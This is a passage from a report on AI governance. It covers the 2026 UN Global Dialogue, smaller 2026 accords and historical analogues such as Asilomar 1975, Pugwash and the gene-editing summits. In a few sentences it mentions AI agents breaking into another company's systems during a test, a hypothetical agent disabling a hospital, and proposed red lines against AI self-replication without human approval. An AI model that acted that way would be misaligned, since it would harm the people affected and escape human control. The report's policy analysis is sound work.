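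Transparency, accountability and human oversight all ranked high, according to IT-Online, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few AI engineers and little computing power may see being left behind as the main danger, while a charity that helps people contest automated decisions has more reason to ask whether the systems are safe to use.

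The UN could have justified building the agenda around capacity if it had consulted only governments, or starting with safety if it had left them out. It could also have reached either result from the same 1,532 forms, depending on how it weighted them. Civil society sent more submissions than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), so a simple count would favour its priorities, while giving each country one vote would favour those of governments.

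The organisers grouped the seven themes into four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, bridging AI divides, safety, and human rights. The UN says it based the grouping on feedback from member states. Safety comes first in the UN's list of the original themes but third among the clusters. Aneja and Gupta criticise the order of the clusters because they think it rests on the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. But the order is weak evidence of whose views counted most, since safety had its own session and some sessions ran at the same time.

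The submissions also came from people who chose to write them, so the results do not show that most people in the world put safety first. More than half came from Asia and Africa, a far better spread than the guest list at Bletchley had, but respondents had to hear about the consultation and find time for the form, which is easier for an organisation with policy staff. Even the contrast between the groups may partly reflect which governments and charities happened to reply.

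The wording of the question adds to the doubt. Respondents had to combine what they thought urgent with what they were willing to work on, so a laboratory that tests models would naturally choose safety. More than 500 submissions called for the process to continue after July, but this is even weaker evidence, because people who think a consultation is pointless rarely respond to it.

### What came out of Geneva

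The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent, but Tanner and colleagues report that it took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

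The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
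3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of these. None specifies a deadline, a sum of money, or which companies or governments should change what they do. Aneja and Gupta similarly complain that participants in the discussions made little attempt to identify who was responsible for the harms. They also found little discussion of the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

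The delegations' statements help explain why they agreed on so little. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. Access to the technology was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments. Capacity-building may therefore do well in a universal forum simply because it divides governments less.

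Guterres also announced a pledge on AI and child safety and a network for sharing help with capacity-building, and he pressed for a global fund. The UN lists more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and others in an online hub. They are voluntary and, like the Seoul promises, will need someone to check whether they are carried out.

Civil society had better access in some respects than it did at the summits. Anyone could comment on the themes before the programme was final, and a stakeholder representative and a member state co-chaired each cluster. But five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. They also asked the secretariat to help people get visas.

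The coalitions sent their proposals in July, while the co-chairs could still change the summary. They wanted a precautionary approach as the baseline for AI and a list of uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass surveillance with biometric data. Neither proposal appears among the four areas of agreement. Their place on the five levels of access let them try to influence the drafting, but two ambassadors decided what the summary would include.

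### The plans for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva AI Summit. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Before the meeting, the panel will publish its next annual report and short briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

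Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. They must also hold consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. An agreement between governments would carry more weight than a summary by two ambassadors, but the people who put safety first have no vote on it.

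The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published before the first Dialogue, had suggested explicit targets for a balanced mix of participants. The centre wanted the meeting to reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it. Targets would help with self-selection, since the organisers could see which groups were missing and seek them out.

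It is uncertain whether the Dialogue will continue after New York. The UN describes it as a recurring annual event, but Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a July meeting on AI cooperation understood the Dialogue to have a mandate to meet only once more.

### The smaller meetings

Several much smaller groups also made arrangements on AI in 2026.

| Meeting or initiative | Who took part | What came out |
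|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | G7 leaders, five partner countries and AI executives | Nine declarations, including one on the safety of minors online |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July | 29 countries | An agreement to establish the organisation |
| US-China AI dialogue, September | Two governments | A channel for AI incidents and a plan for further talks |
| White House accord, September | The US president and six companies | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors |

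In Évian, the French hosts invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The leaders agreed to promote services for minors that are safe by design, including chatbots that adjust their language when they talk to children. Although the heads of leading AI laboratories attended, the leaders agreed on more about child safety than about frontier risks. They also did not mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in their texts, even though officials had updated its reporting scheme only a month earlier.

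Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, disliked what the lunch stood for. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she contrasted a conversation between "the powerful and the more powerful" with the UN panel. She had a stake in the UN process because she was about to co-lead the Dialogue's session on safety.

The US-China dialogue is smaller still. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, the next due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days later, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies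 accepted outside auditors, which goes further than the Seoul commitments.

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a partner that helps countries build their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. Some participants at the July meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw it as more symbolism than commitment. They also worried that the organization and Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, would push countries into two rival camps.

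Small groups have also formed inside the UN system. In July the ITU launched a commission of about 44 members in which heads of state and UN officials sit with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. It includes the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo, which gives a few African governments closer contact with these companies than they would get at a meeting of 3,000 people.

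### Who can act and who bears the effects

The panel's own figures support the case for small groups. If about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in two countries, an agreement between those two could affect frontier AI more than one among the other 191. Chesterman adds that a few companies make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. Governments still have some power over these companies, for example through export controls on advanced chips. But unlike a UN meeting, the heads of six companies can change a release date this month.

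Large forums can also be very slow when powerful countries have something to lose. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Progress has been halting, partly because states can't agree on definitions. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Some participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

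Still, the small meetings of 2026 produced little that is binding. The White House accord is voluntary, and the agreement between Washington and Beijing is mostly to keep talking. Bringing the right people together makes action possible, but they may prefer not to act. The UN panel reported in under five months, so a universal body is not always slow. Scientists summarising evidence can evidently work much faster than governments that have to agree on rules.

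Universal membership matters most to countries that can't get into the smaller meetings. If an AI agent built in California disables a hospital in Ghana, a channel between Washington and Beijing gives the Ghanaian government no right to be told why. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN approach cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but argues that it can strengthen other countries' collective position, for instance through shared safety baselines. Such baselines would help because it is harder for a developer to ignore conditions set by fifty countries than the same conditions set by one small country.

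Vague texts can also be a start. Chesterman points out that governments deliberately began the modern human rights system with commitments that were shallow but that many states could join. That system took decades to develop, however, and frontier AI is changing much faster. The comparison is also a poor defence of the Dialogue if each year's summary is as general as the last.

Giving every government a seat still leaves out some of the people AI affects, so it corrects the imbalance between countries much better than the imbalance within them. In the submissions, governments had different priorities from most of the other groups. Domestic surveillance, which few governments would want to raise, was largely missing from the discussions in Geneva.

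The two kinds of meeting could be more useful to each other without requiring 193 governments to negotiate how to train a model. The companies in the White House accord could present their auditors' findings in New York, where governments without a frontier laboratory could question them. The United States and China could also agree to warn other countries about incidents that affect them.

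## Earlier scientific summits: Asilomar, Pugwash and gene editing

In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. The day after the meeting, a US government committee adopted those rules for all federally supported laboratories. This was more than the small AI meetings of 2026 achieved. Both supporters and opponents of letting scientists govern their own work now use Asilomar as a standard example.

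### The 1974 letter and the moratorium

The rules concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He might then have put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of what followed. Fredrickson is well informed but not neutral, because he soon became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, and had to turn the Asilomar agreement into detailed rules.

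By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made such experiments much easier. Participants at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some scientists were by then planning the same type of experiment he had given up.

Berg met six colleagues in April 1974, and in July they published a letter with four recommendations:

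1. Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, which are rings of DNA that bacteria can pass on, or to the DNA of other viruses.
2. Scientists should think carefully before joining any animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria.
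3. NIH should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
4. The scientists involved should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many had protested against it. It covered only two types of experiment, and Berg's group expected to review it within a year. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with AI risk, reports that the group kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The signatories were also leading figures in the field, and some were giving up experiments of their own.

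### The guest list and the agenda

Berg asked for suggestions, but he drew up the final invitation list himself. About 90 of the guests were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. He chose them for their expertise, and none of them represented an organisation. The list included four lawyers and a few scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle. Sixteen journalists also came, having promised to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists, and others later complained that the organisers had left out experts on health and the environment.

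The organisers wanted the guests to decide which experiments were safe to resume and with what precautions. They kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore have said that the meeting succeeded largely because they limited it to scientific questions. The historian Susan Wright sees a political purpose in that limit. In an email published in Biosafety Now's advocacy newsletter, *spineless again*, she argued that the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

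Two of the missing subjects were more urgent than most guests knew. Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation were involved in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had also discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were seeking a patent on a key technique, but he decided to say nothing. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), if the news had got out, it would have looked as if the scientists wanted to end the moratorium to make money, and this would probably have wrecked the meeting.

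Berg's silence about the patent may have saved the agreement, but it was a serious failing. The public had to trust that the scientists were putting safety before their own interests, and the guests could not properly judge whether they were without knowing about the patent.

### The debate and the lawyers' session

Baltimore opened the conference by warning the guests that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They soon argued over how strict the rules should be and who knew enough to write them. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one working group which of them had experience handling germs that could cause one. They admitted they had too little. Many molecular biologists had come from other fields and had only basic training in working safely with microbes.

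On the third morning the guests received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signatories, who included molecular biologists, argued that scientists could not regulate this research wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

That evening three lawyers spoke. Daniel Singer and Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public, which was paying for their research, would insist on taking part in decisions about it. Roger Dworkin then explained what might happen in court if someone fell ill. He covered negligence, strict liability (under which people may have to pay for harm even if they were careful) and compensation for workers. He also suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. This session probably did the most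 to focus the scientists' attention, and it happened partly because Dworkin had asked Berg for the chance to speak. Fredrickson writes that the scientists became more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

The five organisers spent the night writing a statement and presented it at 8.30 the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, another organiser, proposed testing support for resuming work with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority was in favour. When Berg put the whole statement to the participants, only four or five people opposed it. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the new technique, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

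The organisers edited the statement again after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes. Cohen and his co-inventor, Herbert Boyer, later claimed that the atmosphere had made people afraid to vote as they wished. They had a stake in the patent, so their account needs some caution too. On the five levels of access, all the scientists could speak and most had a vote of some kind, but a handful of people controlled the drafting. A handful also control the drafting at the AI summits, but at Asilomar the people outside that group could at least force a vote on a sentence.

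### The containment rules and their route into policy

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended stronger containment for experiments with a higher estimated risk. It described four levels of containment and advised against a further group of experiments for the time being.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions, added to those of the level above |
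|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no food, drink or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that may release droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory; organisms that grow poorly outside it |
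| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested organisms |
| Deferred | Work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, or with more than 10 litres of culture that could make harmful products | None good enough at the time |

Brenner promoted biological containment, the idea of using organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory. Gloves and air locks work only if people use them properly, but a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory should do little harm even if someone makes a mistake. Some participants worked late into the night on designing a safer bacterium. The principle was sound, although the weakened bacteria that scientists later produced proved hardier than they had believed.

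The rules were also specific enough for outsiders to check. For example, an inspector could measure whether a flask held more than 10 litres. The scientists expected to revise the risk levels as they learned more, and they recommended annual workshops to do so.

NIH's new advisory committee met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH was well placed to write the detailed version because it was both the main funder and a leading research institution. NIH published its guidelines in July 1976, after a public review of the draft. Scientists who wanted NIH money had to follow them, and that included almost all American academics in the field. Companies didn't have to follow them but apparently did anyway,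 often more rigorously than universities. They had more money for safety and good reason to fear an accident.

NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. The basic protocols still apply in the United States and have influenced regulation worldwide, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

### Senator Kennedy and the citizens of Cambridge

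Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the scientists' attempt to take responsibility commendable but inadequate. Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies, quotes his objection that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Kennedy argued that the issues went far beyond the scientists' technical competence. A biologist can estimate how likely a bacterium is to escape, but that estimate doesn't settle how much risk the neighbours should accept, or for whose benefit.

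In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a chance to decide for themselves when Harvard University planned a laboratory there for moderate-risk recombinant DNA work. After crowded public hearings, the city council suspended the riskier kinds of this research and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its eight members were local residents who did not work on recombinant DNA. They included a businessman who had been mayor, a physician, a nurse, a structural engineer and a community activist.

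The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months. Its members heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and held a debate in which the opposing experts could question one another. Their task was to decide whether the research could go ahead in their city without an unreasonable risk to public health, and they had to learn a good deal of biology to do it.

In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards: a city committee to oversee the work, better monitoring of the organisms and of laboratory workers' health, and a community representative on the universities' own safety committees. The council passed an ordinance based on their report the following month.

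The board's conclusion was close to the scientists'. This weakens both the fear that ordinary people would have stopped the research if asked and the claim that scientists had written rules no outsider could accept. The main difference was that Cambridge residents now had rules their own council had adopted, and some power to check that the universities obeyed them. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one city with an unusually educated population, and its board had months to work on a single local question.

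Congress also considered acting. A House subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between March and September 1977 (U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). But no federal law followed, and Wright devotes a chapter of *Molecular Politics* (1994) to how legislation was "derailed". Berg later thought that politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects. Experts also met in 1977 to review new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous, which presumably reduced support for legislation too.

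### Responsible restraint or a way to avoid control

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped, and agreed on precautions before anyone was hurt. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, says the moratorium and the conference are widely regarded as examples of successful governance under uncertainty. Berg believes that scientists won a good deal of public trust by being open about the risks.

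Critics see these events as an attempt to keep decisions in scientists' hands. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, argued in 2025 that Asilomar established a habit of treating technical knowledge as what matters most in any dispute about technology. The Ford School's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025) reports her view that the narrow agenda left out the growing power of large agricultural companies, the privatisation of public goods and ethical concerns. She thinks people lost trust in science because they felt its effects but had little chance to shape it.

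Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise finds Asilomar's legacy less in its rules than in its model of scientists securing public trust by governing themselves. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, objects that when scientists define the problem as laboratory safety, they have already decided which questions the public may ask. Someone who worries about who owns genes then appears to misunderstand the issue, when they are raising a different one. In 2018 she and Hurlbut proposed an alternative, a global observatory for gene editing that would collect perspectives scientific bodies tend to overlook and bring them into the debate.

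Some people defend a narrower debate. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, Victor McElheny (2015), who covered the 1975 conference for the New York Times, took the turmoil around Asilomar as a warning that irrationality could derail the discussion of gene editing. Opening a debate does carry that risk, but the Cambridge board suggests that much depends on whether people have the time and help to study the question.

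There is evidence both that the scientists sincerely worried about an accident and that they wanted to remain in charge, and the two motives are compatible. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, when the dispute had hardly spread beyond his colleagues, so he was unlikely to be trying to avoid a law. By the last night of the 1975 conference, however, fear of outside control was clearly pushing people towards an agreement.

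It is harder to say whether the rules worked. The feared organisms never appeared, but the danger seems to have been very small, so the precautions had little to prevent. Grace doubts that the scientists would necessarily have halted a large part of their field if the evidence of danger had been stronger but still inconclusive. Asilomar does show that scientists could agree on burdensome precautions, follow them and relax them later. The critics' strongest objection is about who made the decision, and a good safety record doesn't address it.

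### What changed at the fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar". Rice University and Stanford University organised the conference with the Science History Institute. The institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a deliberately broader group than in 1975. Participants came from six continents and included social scientists, Indigenous people, activists and artists. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* also mentions 60 "next-generation leaders". The 1975 meeting had few women and nobody from China or the Global South.

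The agenda was also broader, covering biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement. One new concern was "mirror life", organisms that scientists could theoretically build from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might offer no defence against them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who has called for a moratorium on mirror life, told Michigan Public (2025) that designing something that doesn't exist in nature is very different from combining existing organisms, as scientists did in the 1970s.

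The participants produced 27 short texts, which they called "entreaties". Each needed the support of only 10% of participants, about 30 people, to be published, so they did not form a single agreement like the one reached in 1975. Cobb, who took part, regards them as a starting point and found the young researchers particularly willing to raise questions of equity and access. A participant writing for GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, complained of "PR boot camps" and scientists who said they didn't want to be governed.

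The 1975 participants had one narrow question, experiments waiting to resume and an NIH committee ready to use their answer. The 2025 participants had none of these, so the wider guest list alone may not have prevented agreement. A diverse group with a single decision to make might have done much better, as the Cambridge board did.

Even this broad meeting included no debate on some important subjects, such as human genetic engineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The organisers had not excluded these topics, and had specifically drawn attention to the virus experiments, but participants concentrated on other things. A more open agenda lets people raise a neglected question, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will raise it or that others will take it up.

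### Pugwash and private talks between rivals

Near the end of the 1975 conference, a Soviet delegate told his colleagues that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The secret weapons programme made this at best half true, but scientists from the two sides had been meeting in that hope since 1957, when 22 of them gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955.

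The participants attend as individuals and talk in private. This disadvantages the public, who can't hear what they say, but it can help rivals. A scientist can suggest a compromise that their government has not approved, and the government can disown it if it goes badly. People can admit doubts about their own side's policy without the press reporting it. Scientists who disagree about politics may also agree on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, which matters a great deal if governments want to ban nuclear tests. Participants who have influence with ministers can also pass the best arguments on to them.

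There is reasonable evidence that ideas from Pugwash conferences sometimes reached government negotiations. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to help monitor a test ban. The Soviet government took up the idea in negotiations within months. However, the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 fell short of what the Pugwash participants wanted because it still permitted underground tests.

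Missile defence is a more impressive example. In the 1960s, American scientists used Pugwash and related meetings to argue that missile defences would drive the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many Soviet officials thought this absurd, since a defensive weapon seemed harmless. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending that view in 1967, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded from Soviet archives and interviews that the scientists' contacts had helped to change Soviet thinking.

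American officials also made the same argument directly, and both governments had reason to doubt that expensive defences would work. It is therefore much safer to claim that Pugwash helped than that it caused the treaty. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat, but the prize recognises the effort and is no further evidence of its effect.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, take a similar approach. Senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, meet in small groups and then publish a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction.

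These meetings could be useful for the same reasons as Pugwash, especially when official relations are poor. Scientists might work out how one country could verify another's tests without obtaining its models. Governments could then take up such ideas in the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing. But there is no evidence yet comparable to Evangelista's. Researchers would need to find officials who changed a position because of the meetings, or drafts that show where a proposal came from.

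Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, so a scientist only had to persuade a few officials. Companies control frontier AI, so an official in either capital who accepts a red line must then get those companies to respect it. Closed talks are easiest to justify when they are meant to find out what rivals could agree on. They are a poor place to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, because those people have no access at any of the five levels.

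### Gene editing and the limits of agreement

By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise tool for editing genes. It offered new treatments for disease, but it also made it possible to edit human embryos and so change the DNA a person passes on to their descendants. Some scientists called for a moratorium, and Asilomar was the obvious model.

National scientific academies, including those of the United States, Britain and China, helped organise the first international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. This test was more ambitious than Asilomar's because it included public values as well as laboratory safety. But nobody had the authority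 to decide when society had agreed, or to stop someone who went ahead before then.

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers condemned his work as irresponsible, but they could not punish him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer counts the births as a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it.

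Their silence points to a practical weakness. Researchers knew from the agreement what their colleagues considered unacceptable, but the summit had set up no office to receive warnings about violations and no procedure for investigating them. A researcher who suspected He of breaking the agreement could disapprove of him privately but could not report him through the summit.

The births also divided the scientists who might have strengthened the rules. Several prominent researchers called for a global moratorium in 2019, under which countries would voluntarily refuse to approve pregnancies from edited embryos. Others agreed the problem was serious but thought a moratorium unnecessary or unhelpful. National academies and the World Health Organization later recommended criteria and forms of oversight instead. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers still considered heritable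 editing unacceptable for the time being.

The summits had some effect. Most countries prohibit the practice, and the earlier agreement made it hard for He to claim to be a pioneer in a field without norms. Those norms may well have held most researchers back, although nobody can count the experiments that didn't happen. But a Chinese court punished He, and a scientist in a country with weaker rules might have faced only criticism. In 1975 the enforcer was an American funding agency, which could act before an experiment because the scientist needed its money.

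### The 2017 Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute invited more than 100 people from universities, companies and other organisations to the Asilomar conference centre for a conference on beneficial AI. Its staff drafted a list of principles from proposals in earlier reports and sent it to the participants, who revised it in small groups and then voted. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. They cover research funding, ethics and values, and long-term risks. One is that developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to neglect safety.

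The organisers borrowed the 1975 meeting's location, its name and its idea that the people who build a technology should take responsibility for it early. They did not borrow the parts that had made the earlier agreement effective. There was no moratorium to lift, so nobody lost anything if the meeting failed. The principles were too general for an inspector to check compliance, and no funder was waiting to adopt them. Thousands of people signed, including the heads of leading AI companies, but signing did not oblige them to change any particular experiment.

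Stilgoe thinks the participants were a more inclusive group than in 1975, but he calls the principles "weak and speculative" and sees little sign that such texts have made AI more ethical. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) goes further, arguing that the process put longtermism, a philosophy concerned with humanity's distant future, on the agenda, restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over the rules. The first claim is only partly fair, since many of the principles concern privacy, transparency and the sharing of benefits. The objection about public engagement is harder to answer, because 90% support among invited guests is not evidence of what anyone else thought.

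The principles may still have contributed modestly to later promises, such as the companies' commitments in Seoul, by making it normal for a developer to acknowledge severe risks.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Nuclear weapons and Pugwash | Heritable gene editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the technology | Mostly university scientists | Governments | Researchers and clinics in many countries | A few companies |
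| Commercial stakes | No products yet, but a patent application | Minor beside the military stakes | Some, especially for fertility clinics | Very large |
| Size of the field | Small, and its leaders knew one another | Few governments and a small circle of advisers | Large and spread across the world | Few leading developers, but very many users |
| Route into binding rules | Conditions on public funding | Treaties between governments | National laws, which differ | Mostly voluntary promises, with some laws in the EU and US states |

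AI and recombinant DNA create similar kinds of uncertainty. In both cases, experts disagree about dangers that may never appear, and a single serious mistake could be impossible to reverse. The people who know each technology best also want to keep using it, and they tend to judge their own work leniently. Berg, Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists in the 1970s considered their own experiments safe while worrying about other people's.

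One supposed difference between the two fields has shrunk since Grace compared them in 2015. She thought the greatest contrast was that AI researchers were preparing for risks more than 15 years away, while the biologists faced experiments they could do immediately. She also found fewer eminent scientists leading the work on AI risk. Bengio now chairs the summits' scientific report, and AI agents have already broken into another company's systems during a test. Waiting to see whether the problem is real makes less sense now than it might have then.

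The analogy between Asilomar and AI fails most plainly on the moratorium. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Development seems to have accelerated instead, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded an AI company, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out. In 1974 a handful of signatures was enough because the signatories could stop their own experiments and influence most of their colleagues. A company that stops training a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't.

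Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that the small size of the field made voluntary agreement easier at Asilomar in 1975, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. Frontier AI still has the advantage of size, since the heads of the leading companies could fit around a table. Competition is the greater obstacle, and it also makes secrecy more tempting. Even in 1975, with far less money at stake, an organiser hid a patent application from his guests.

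Governments could try to replace the missing funding condition with something that AI companies need as much as biologists needed grants. Advanced chips are one candidate, because governments can track physical goods more easily than software or knowledge. Public contracts are another. Either would give a summit agreement some of the force that NIH gave to Asilomar, if officials first turned the agreement into rules as specific as the 10-litre limit.

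The biologists also had a personal reason to be careful in 1975, because they and their staff would probably have been the first to fall ill if an organism had escaped. Engineers at AI companies have a much weaker personal reason when the harm falls on people they will never meet, such as someone whose benefits claim is wrongly rejected or whom the police wrongly arrest.

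## Evidence on whether wider participation improves decisions

Supporters of wider participation usually expect people from outside the usual group to improve a decision, make the public more willing to accept it and make it more likely to be carried out. These claims need separate evidence because any one of them can be true without the others. For example, ideas from the Seoul company commitments reached the law without visible help from civil society. A summit could also adopt a text that the public likes but that does nothing to reduce any risk.

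A decision is better if it does more about the problem than the likely alternative would have, without unacceptable drawbacks. It is more legitimate if the people it affects believe, or have good reason to believe, that the body had the right to make it. It is implemented if people do what it requires. Beierle and Cayford, who studied public involvement in American environmental decisions, distinguish five aims: bringing public values into decisions, improving their substance, resolving conflict, building trust and educating the public. Advocates don't always check whether participation achieves any of these. According to *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, claims about its results are "often presumed, but rarely proven".

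### Why similar experts add little

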